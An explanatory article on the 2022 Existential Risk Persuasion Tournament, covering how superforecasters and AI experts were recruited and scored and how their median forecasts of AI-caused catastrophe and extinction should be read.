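# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's Forecasts of AI Catastrophe and Extinction

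## How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, ran it from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 169 people, about half of them generalists with a record of accurate prediction and half specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. It paid them to forecast, write down their reasons and try to persuade one another. In the best-known results, the median generalist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

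Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament's forecasts therefore predate most of the AI progress that readers today are likely to have in mind.

### Why short-run tournaments needed changing

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, forecasters give probabilities for questions that will soon be settled, such as whether a government will fall by December. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule penalises each forecast by how far it was from the outcome. Under the common Brier rule, the penalty for a forecast of p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone who believes the true probability is q therefore expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to report honestly. After enough questions, the organisers can tell which forecasters are accurate.

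The scheme does not work for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody can wait that long for a score. It also barely separates forecasters who give different low probabilities. If extinction does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 points and one who said 0.1% loses 0.000001, even though their forecasts differed by a factor of ten.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, listed ten difficulties of this kind three months before the tournament began. The first was the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that clearly bear on extinction may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve next year may have little to do with it. They proposed asking both kinds. Organisers can score the short-run questions against what happens, and for the long-run ones they can pay forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters'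 answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also called for rewards for good explanations, because policymakers seldom act on a number alone, and for practice with probabilities below 1%, which few people handle well.

The three expected the most useful participants to be people who revise their beliefs quickly over short time ranges. They argued that the exercise would be worthwhile even if it improved foresight only one to five years ahead, and they did not claim that anyone could forecast as far as 2100. Readers of the resulting numbers have often assumed a more ambitious goal.

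Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their proceeds to good causes, funded that paper. The tournament was a separate project, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in the field, had not funded it when recruitment opened in the spring of 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, notes that the main tournament left out questions on the deadliest pathogen outbreaks because its funders were concerned about information hazards (details that might help someone build a weapon). FRI put those questions in a separate survey.

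### Who took part

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team co-led by Tetlock that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project selected the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, and that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%.

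That record is the reason for taking superforecasters seriously on unfamiliar subjects, but it comes mostly from geopolitical and economic questions, with horizons of up to about two years. Hadshar says there is little evidence on whether the skill carries over to technical subjects like AI, or to forecasts running decades ahead.

FRI recruited the experts separately. It wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third resolved any disagreements after a group discussion. FRI offered places to those with the most expertise and ended with 80: 32 AI experts, 15 general experts who study long-run risks to humanity as a whole, 12 specialists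 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The experts included published machine-learning researchers, graduate students and think-tank staff, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Participants counted as "domain experts" only on questions in their own field, so a scholar of nuclear arsenals was a non-domain expert on the AI questions. FRI's domain-expert forecasts of AI risk therefore come from AI specialists alone, and only 30 of them answered the question on AI catastrophe. Some FRI write-ups also give a figure for "all experts". *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that this wider group also includes general existential-risk experts and specialists from other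 fields, and that FRI added it because the AI sample is so small.

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Bridget Williams reports, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) on another part of the results. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the landing page for a series of forum posts, reverses the two numbers, and Hadshar's post repeats the error. The reversed numbers must be wrong because the five categories of expert add up to 80, and Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

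Alongside the tournament, FRI asked a separate sample of college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the same questions. These graduates did not take part in the discussions.

### The four stages

Tetlock's team asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure and relies on its forecasts to study whether faster science is worth its dangers.

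1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. FRI placed participants in online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They discussed the questions and could then submit new forecasts.
3. FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The combined team argued the questions through again, and its members again submitted individual forecasts.
4. Each combined team saw the forecasts and discussions of the other teams, and its members could update one last time.

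The first stage shows participants' forecasts before anyone had argued with them, and the second shows how much discussion with like-minded participants changed those forecasts. Superforecasters and AI researchers did not have to answer each other directly until the third stage. The stages after the first make up the persuasion phase, which lasted nearly three months.

Each team wrote a joint rationale setting out the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower numbers. Members did not have to agree, and teams did not submit a joint probability. Members held their discussions in comment threads. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, most of whom he knew only by username.

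*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the tournament had 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later gave the number as 172. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts the dates and parts of a single question separately, since many questions asked for a probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more.

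FRI based the prizes on the two-track plan in the 2022 paper. For questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, it promised money for accuracy once the answers were known. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring. It also paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts well, so that participants had a financial reason to persuade their opponents and understand them.

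Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and many did not finish. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 2023 post that introduced the full results, put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. But the published AI catastrophe figures include forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 30 of the 32 AI experts. The medians must then include the last recorded forecasts of people who dropped out, some of whom may have left before the two groups met.

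### The two AI questions

In FRI's short definition, an AI catastrophe occurs when ">10% of humans die within 5 years" because of AI. The tournament's pathogen questions, which have the same form but a 1% threshold, specify that the deaths must occur "within a 5-year period" and that the percentage is a share of the people alive when that period begins. At the 2022 world population of about 8 billion, the AI threshold is about 800 million deaths.

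If an AI system designed and released a virus that killed 900 million people in three years, that would count as an AI catastrophe. Suppose instead that AI systems gradually took over the world's farmland and power supply, and a billion people died of the resulting shortages at an even pace over twenty years. Although more people would die, the event would not count, because no five-year period would contain more than about 250 million of the deaths.

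For extinction, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or reduce the global population below 5,000" by the same three dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100. AI systems that killed everyone except 3,000 people at remote polar and island stations would therefore have caused extinction under this definition. If they destroyed every city and state on Earth but left 50 million people farming by hand, that would not count as extinction, even if civilisation never recovered, though it would count as an AI catastrophe if the deaths came quickly enough.

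Almost any extinction caused by AI would also count as an AI catastrophe, so a sensible forecaster gives extinction the lower probability. Only the catastrophe question has a five-year window, so a population decline spread over most of a century could count as extinction without counting as a catastrophe.

Both questions concern only human deaths, so neither covers a future in which AI systems hold all political and economic power but humans live on in comfort, even if some people would consider that future bad. Each forecast covers the whole period up to its date. An event in 2040 would therefore count towards both the 2050 and 2100 forecasts, so nobody's probability should be lower for a later date.

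### Why FRI reports medians

FRI finds a group's median forecast by ordering its members' probabilities and taking the middle one. With 88 superforecasters, the median is halfway between the 44th and 45th probabilities.

The alternative would be the mean, which a few people can dominate when probabilities are this small. One participant has said that he put AI extinction at 22%. Among 88 forecasters, a single answer that high adds a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, which is about two-thirds of the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If he had said 90%, the mean would have risen by another three-quarters of a point and the median would not have changed. The median is also little affected by careless answers and misplaced decimal points.

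*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the questions that had resolved by then, found that the median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. Those were near-term questions, though, and a method that works well for combining forecasts of next year's events may not work well for extinction.

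The median is stable because it ignores how high the high answers are. If 45 of the 88 had said zero and the other 43 had said 50%, the median would be zero, and anyone who used it to decide how much to spend on prevention would be making a serious mistake. The median also does not show how unsure people were. A narrow confidence interval around it means that FRI has located the middle of the group precisely, but the members may still be deeply uncertain or disagree widely. The person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the next, so a set of medians may lack the consistency that one person's beliefs should have.

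## The forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction

The table gives each group's final median forecasts from 2022, as Hadshar reports them.

| Event | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
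| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the AI experts' is one in 5,000. For 2100, the medians are about one in 263 and one in 33. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, placed most of the risk after 2050. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 is only 8% of their median for 2100, compared with 37% for the AI experts.

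The forecasts were roughly in line with existing estimates, which Hadshar lists alongside them. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 3.99% chance of an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than a tenth by 2100, which falls between the two groups' forecasts. Its figure for a loss of more than 95% was 1.9%, also between the two groups, but that loss could leave nearly 400 million people alive, far more than FRI's extinction question allows. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is well above both groups' extinction medians. But it covers the period to 2120 and is the chance that unaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction.

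### How far apart the groups were

The AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 9.87 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', and their median for AI extinction is 2.62 points higher. The gap in percentage points is almost four times as large for catastrophe as for extinction. The relative gap is larger for extinction, where the experts' median is about 7.9 times the superforecasters', compared with about 5.6 times for catastrophe.

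Percentage points are useful for adding up expected harm. With a threshold of about 800 million deaths, a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe corresponds to an expected toll of at least 17 million people, and a 12% chance to at least 96 million. Ratios measure a disagreement relative to the size of the estimates. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are about ten points apart, as are forecasts of 2.13% and 12%, but most people would say that forecasters at 50% and 60% broadly agree.

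Odds divide the chance that an event happens by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p). The superforecasters' median for catastrophe becomes odds of about 1 to 46 and the experts' about 1 to 7.3, which differ by a factor of 6.3. The extinction medians differ by a factor of 8.1. Both factors are close to the ratios of the probabilities because 1 − p is nearly 1 when p is small. Odds are useful for measuring how much evidence separates two people because, under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much likelier that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. To move from the superforecasters' median to the experts', someone would need evidence 6.3 times likelier if an AI catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Evidence that strong would take a person from 50% to 86%, whereas moving from 50% to 60% requires a factor of only 1.5.

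Whether the groups disagree more or less about later dates depends on how the disagreement is measured. For extinction, the gap between their forecasts grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 1.07 for 2050 and 2.62 for 2100, but the ratio of the higher forecast to the lower falls from 200 to about 37 and then to 7.9.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it wrote that the groups were furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The gaps are closer in size when measured as ratios. A reader's comment below the announcement gives the medians for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for nuclear experts, a ratio of 7.4, nearly as large as the ratio for AI.

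### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 is about 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, and for the AI experts the figure is 25%. Because these are ratios of group medians, the 18% is not necessarily the chance that the typical superforecaster would give of an AI catastrophe, if one comes, killing nearly everyone.

The shares give a rough idea of where the groups disagree. For 2100, the 7.9-fold gap on extinction is the 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe multiplied by a further 1.4, so most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all, and comparatively little about whether the deaths would stop there. For 2050, by contrast, the shares are 4% and 22%, so the 37-fold gap on extinction is a 6.8-fold gap on catastrophe multiplied by a further 5.4.

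Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast doesn't necessarily give the median forecaster's probability that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the result may not match anyone's. Suppose Ana puts catastrophe at 1% and extinction at 0.9%, Ben says 2% and 0.02%, and Carla says 10% and 0.1%. The median for catastrophe is Ben's 2% and the median for extinction is Carla's 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 5%. But Ana thinks a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of ending in extinction, while Ben and Carla both think the chance is 1%, so the median is 1% and none of the three believes 5%.

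The median probability of extinction given a catastrophe should be calculated by dividing each person's extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast, then taking the median of the results. This assumes that every AI extinction would also count as an AI catastrophe, which might not always hold because of the five-year window. The shares of risk before 2050 given above also divide one median by another, so they need the same caution.

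### The spread inside each group

Individual forecasters disagreed far more than the medians did. In the individual answers FRI published, the superforecasters' highest probability of AI extinction by 2100 is about eleven orders of magnitude above their lowest nonzero one. Two of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities far below the rest, and the other 27 are spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

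*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the same data, pools 163 participants from all backgrounds. It expresses each forecast as an annual risk. When these are converted back to risks for the period from 2023 to 2100, the 5th percentile is about one in a million, the median is 1% and the 95th percentile is 37%. Those figures leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplying them, and zero times anything is zero. The analysis assumes they meant a risk too small to be worth writing down, which is more likely.

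The 95th percentile of participants' estimates of the annual risk of AI extinction is 489,000 times the 5th. For nuclear extinction the factor is 5,760, so participants disagreed much less about nuclear weapons. The usual ways of averaging the answers change the annual AI figure by a factor of 22 at most, so the figure depends far more on which participants one believes than on how one averages their answers. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates than the rest of their group.

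The AI experts' forecasts varied more for 2030 than for 2100, and their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. One superforecaster answered 21.9% to that question in the first stage, while the superforecasters' final median was one in a million. FRI's charts omit such high answers because the scale ends a little above the 95th percentile of participants.

### What the confidence intervals measure

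The Forecasting Research Institute's 95% confidence intervals look surprisingly narrow next to this scatter. One reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that the upper end of the interval for total extinction risk by 2100 was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Another replied that the intervals describe only where the median lies.

Such an interval can be so narrow because, under a standard method, it depends only on answers near the middle. With 88 answers in order, the 95% interval for the median runs from roughly the 35th to the 54th. The 34 people below that range and the 34 above it could have given far more extreme answers without changing the interval. Forecasters also like round numbers, so many answers near the middle share the same few values, which narrows the interval further. With only 29 AI experts, the interval runs from about the 9th answer to the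 21st and covers nearly half the group.

The medians can still shift when the list of people changes. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a follow-up survey. Hadshar reports that their median tournament forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88 superforecasters. Removing ten people can shift the median by at most five places in the ranking, so the forecasts just below 0.38% must be fairly far apart. Among the 21 AI experts in the same comparison, the median was 2% instead of 3%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' changed less, from 7.9 to 8.9. On this check at least, the finding that the experts' median was several times higher is more reliable than either median alone.

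The confidence intervals also assume that the participants were a random sample of superforecasters or AI experts. They were volunteers whom FRI had selected, so the intervals understate how much another group's median might differ.

### The link with forecasts of other risks

People who forecast a high risk from AI also tended to forecast high risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the forecasts as highly correlated across topics.

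Some correlation is reasonable even if everyone judges each risk on its merits. Several teams thought an AI catastrophe might come about through an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war, so someone who considers those weapons especially dangerous has a reason to raise their AI forecast too. More general beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, or how well governments respond to new threats, may also affect all of a person's forecasts. And people attach different numbers to the same words. If one forecaster writes 1% for "very unlikely" and another writes 0.001%, their answers will differ a thousandfold for every outcome they both consider very unlikely.

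General pessimism does not fit the evidence so well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. General pessimism should have affected both.

Because forecasts of different dangers are correlated, part of the difference between two people's AI forecasts may have little to do with AI. Comparing a group's AI forecast with its forecasts of other dangers removes some of this shared component, and the superforecasters then look much less dismissive of AI risk. Their median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons.

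### Where participants would put money and researchers

FRI surveyed the participants before and after the tournament on how they would divide resources among the different risks. Hadshar gives the three questions:

- how to divide an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk;
- how to assign 100 new researchers, all generalists who could work in many fields;
- how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophic risks.

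Two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, and AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve results. The exception was the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. In both surveys, both groups gave AI their smallest percentage on that question.

FRI suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded. The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to existing efforts, whereas the $50 billion question assumes no existing spending. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one danger has a 4% probability and already receives $5 billion a year, while another has a 2% probability and receives $100 million. If each doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of a risk, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to the probability divided by the money already spent. The next dollar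 then does 25 times as much good on the less likely danger. If neither danger had any existing funding, that advantage would disappear and the more likely danger would have the stronger claim to the money.

The wording of the questions may also be part of the explanation. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, and superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. The $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, and they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Neither account explains why superforecasters had put AI first on the same question before the tournament. Some of them may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two surveys may have had somewhat different respondents.

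An unlikely risk can therefore still be a high priority. The superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction at only 0.38%, but it would kill everyone on Earth, and they considered other causes of extinction even less likely. Priority also depends on whether money can reduce the danger. If nothing could be done about AI risk, it would deserve no funding whether its probability was 0.38% or 3%.

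The surveys rank AI only against the other risks on the list. Participants had to divide the whole $10,000 among those risks, even if they considered all of them negligible. The answers therefore don't show whether a government should move money from hospitals to AI safety. The eightfold gap between the groups' extinction forecasts would matter a great deal for that decision.

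## Scoring, recruitment and question wording

The gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts may reflect different judgements about AI, but some of it could come from how FRI obtained them. Nobody in 2022 could check a forecast for 2100, so FRI had to reward participants for something other than accuracy. Many of its experts also had ties to a community that already worried about AI, and the questions called for very small probabilities, which people tend to state inconsistently.

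### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger and colleagues describe the basic version of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money for predicting one another's answers:

1. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and keep the teams apart.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and submits a number.
3. The organisers find each team's median.
4. They pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between that person's number and the other team's median, with a smaller prize for a larger distance.

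The other team's median can be calculated as soon as everyone has answered, so forecasters can learn within days how well they did on a question about 2100.

FRI used a variant of reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Participants whose predictions came closest earned the highest reciprocal scores.

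Suppose Dora predicts that the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 will be 1% among superforecasters and 4% among AI experts, while Eli predicts 0.5% and 8%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. If the score is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, Dora's penalty is 0.62² + 1² = 1.38 and Eli's is 0.12² + 5² = 25.01. Dora's penalty is far lower, although Eli's prediction for the superforecasters was closer.

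Dora's own forecast does not enter the calculation, so her score would be the same whether she believed the chance of extinction was 0.001% or 40%. For long-range questions, the score therefore rewarded people for understanding other participants, and FRI relied largely on participants to report their own beliefs honestly. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *the extinction tournament* describes the incentives similarly, as a supplement to asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

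Squared distances also barely penalise large relative errors in small numbers. If Eli had predicted 0.0001% for the superforecasters, which is 3,800 times too low, his penalty would have risen by only 0.13. Karger and colleagues recommended logarithmic scoring for extinction questions because the Brier rule has a similar weakness. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave an event 1% loses 4.6 points if it happens, and one who gave it 0.1% loses 6.9. The Brier penalties, 0.98 and 0.998, are almost equal. Someone who answered exactly zero, as seven participants did for AI extinction, would lose infinitely many points under the logarithmic rule if the event happened.

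### Why predicting others might produce honest forecasts

Forecasters might settle on an easy answer instead of looking for the right one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical forecasters who must estimate the death toll from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if their answers match. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so either easy answer is stable.

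Now suppose Bob and Charlie believe that at least one of the three players always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million. No other answer can win, so they do the work too, even if they don't know which player always does it.

A more general model lets forecasters choose how hard to work. Let θ be the best possible forecast, which the organisers want but cannot observe. A forecaster who puts in effort e, at a cost of C(e), obtains an estimate θᵢ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so large errors become less likely with more work. She then submits a forecast f. If f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, her payoff is

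U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the prize for being close to the others. Her payoff is highest when she submits a weighted average of two expectations:

f = [α/(α + π)] × E[θ | θᵢ] + [π/(α + π)] × E[f̄ | θᵢ]

The first expectation is her best guess at the truth, given what she has found, and the second is her best guess at the others' average. If she thinks the others are honest and unbiased, both equal θᵢ, and she does best by reporting θᵢ.

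The prize also encourages effort. In a large group of honest forecasters, the average is very close to θ, so her expected penalty for inaccuracy is (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort lowers her payoff by c, her best level of effort is e = √((α + π)/c). Quadrupling α + π doubles her effort and halves the variance of her estimate. Without reciprocal scoring, π is zero, and the organisers cannot use a prize for accuracy to encourage more careful work.

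The argument fails if she expects the others to be wrong. Suppose her own estimate of a risk is 2%, she expects the others to average 6%, and the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth. Her best forecast is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%. FRI asked for the two numbers separately, so a participant could report 2% as her own forecast and still predict 6% for the others. The drawback is that the prize no longer depends on her own forecast.

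Another difficulty is that forecasters have no reason to use private knowledge, such as an important article they found in an obscure language, when predicting the forecasts of people who lack it. Karger and colleagues reply that someone on a large team will probably find the article too. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply is less convincing for AI experts, who are valuable partly because they know things that outsiders could not easily find, such as unpublished results from their own laboratories.

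Karger and other colleagues reported the experimental support in 2021. Forecasters who predicted one another's answers were often as accurate as those who predicted events directly, and accuracy on the two tasks was highly correlated when both concerned the same short period. Nobody knew how quickly that correlation would fade over longer periods.

Karger and colleagues expected reciprocal scoring to help most with distant dates. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy had declined fastest among experts with one big theory who made five-year forecasts in their own field, and he attributed this to the long wait for feedback. For illustration, Karger and colleagues assumed in the 2022 paper that forecasters' advantage over an uninformed guess shrinks with the square root of the number of years. At the rates they chose, 47% of the short-run advantage would remain after 50 years with reciprocal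 scoring and 13% without it. These figures are guesses. Karger and colleagues also warned that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

### Better scorers gave lower forecasts

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. The table uses Hadshar's figures for 2100 to compare the top fifth of each group, ranked by reciprocal score, with the whole group.

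| Group | Forecasters | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, top fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, top fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |
| All AI experts | 30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction | 12% | 3% |

The best-scoring AI experts' median for catastrophe is a quarter of their group's median, and their median for extinction is less than a tenth of the group's. The best scorers among AI experts and superforecasters are also much closer to each other than the full groups are. Their medians differ by a factor of 1.6 for catastrophe, compared with 5.6 for the full groups, and by 2.7 for extinction, compared with 7.9. If reciprocal scores identify good judges of distant risks, this is a reason to believe the lower forecasts.

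Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores make more accurate short-run forecasts, but it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts decades ahead. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked short-run accuracy directly, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

People with low forecasts could also have scored better for reasons unrelated to their judgement about AI. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's forecasts. Because the scoring squared the distances, this habit penalizes people with high forecasts far more. Someone who considered extinction impossible and predicted that the AI experts would say 0% would have missed the experts' median of 3% by 3 points. Someone who believed 30% and predicted the same for the experts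 would have missed by 27 points, for a penalty 81 times as large.

Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had this advantage because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Still, experts had no similar advantage in predicting their own group, which counts slightly in the superforecasters' favour.

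The AI experts' 3% is the median of only five answers, so it is one person's answer. Even if the five were a random sample from some larger group, all of their answers would have about a 6% chance of falling on the same side of that group's median.

Outside reviewers wanted more statistical analysis of the tournament as a whole. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) review the full report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges such reviews, published them about a year after the report. In a later comment below FRI's announcement, The Unjournal listed further statistical measures and inference among the major suggestions that the published journal version had not adopted. It had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the versions, and cautioned that the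 model or the reviewers might be mistaken.

### Who signed up

9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 42% of the experts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most important dangers. If FRI's recruitment attracted experts who were already worried, their median forecast would be higher than that of AI specialists generally.

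The 42% covers experts in every field, including climate and pathogens, so the share among AI experts may be higher or lower. If it was the same among the 29 AI experts who forecast AI extinction, about 12 of them were attendees. If those 12 gave the 12 highest forecasts, the median of the remaining 17 would be the ninth-lowest answer in the group. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' forecasts were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty. If the spacing is even on a logarithmic scale, the ninth-lowest answer would be about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The same approximation gives a median of 2.4% for all 29, not far from the actual 3%. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap between the two groups, but only if attendance almost perfectly matched concern about AI.

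A reader of FRI's announcement proposed a different selection effect, that the experts who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters treat forecasting tournaments as a normal use of their time, but spending months debating existential risk with strangers is an unusual choice for a working scientist. The reader suggested recruiting university staff and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects but whose time is equally valuable. If they also gave high forecasts, willingness to join would explain the experts' high forecasts better than knowledge of AI would.

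The nuclear forecasts are hard to explain simply by effective altruists bringing their movement's views to the tournament. Another reader had expected people from that community to consider nuclear extinction unlikely, but the nuclear experts' median forecast was 0.55% by 2100. That is 5.5 times the estimate that Toby Ord, a prominent effective altruist, gave for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the following century, even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. A more general selection effect could explain both the nuclear and AI forecasts, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

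The superforecasters were also volunteers, and some participants doubted the label was reliable. One believed FRI had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. Another said the tournament had accepted him even though he had no relevant qualifications. Their accounts are anonymous and do not show how many such cases there were.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the median probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents whose version of the question covered only the next 100 years.

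This is higher than the 3% from FRI's AI experts, but the AI Impacts question, unlike FRI's, includes futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power. FRI's experts also spent far longer on the subject, could earn money for good predictions and had to explain their reasoning to people who disagreed.

The comparison gives little sign that FRI's AI experts were unusually alarmed for their profession. But only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. If so, both samples would overstate the profession's concern.

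The AI Impacts survey also shows how much wording can matter. Some respondents estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. This cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, which includes it. Yet the median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

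The general public's answers were similar when FRI asked for percentages. Among 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The superforecasters were therefore the only one of these groups with a median below 1%.

### Percentages and odds

FRI then asked the same graduates about extinction in another way. It showed them ten events with known or estimated probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then completed the phrase "1 in X" for the chance of each catastrophe.

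| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Factor by which the estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No new information about AI could explain such a fall. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. A percentage scale brings to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, while the lightning and president examples bring to mind odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. A reader of the results asked whether the same effect produced the tournament's high estimates of extinction from AI.

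Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues warned that people tend to give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and to ignore them otherwise. If so, simply asking about extinction could raise the estimate, and a percentage scale would do little to correct it.

The lower answers are not necessarily better. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' odds for extinction from all causes combined were about 650 times lower. Many of the graduates may have had no settled belief about the risk, whichever format the question used.

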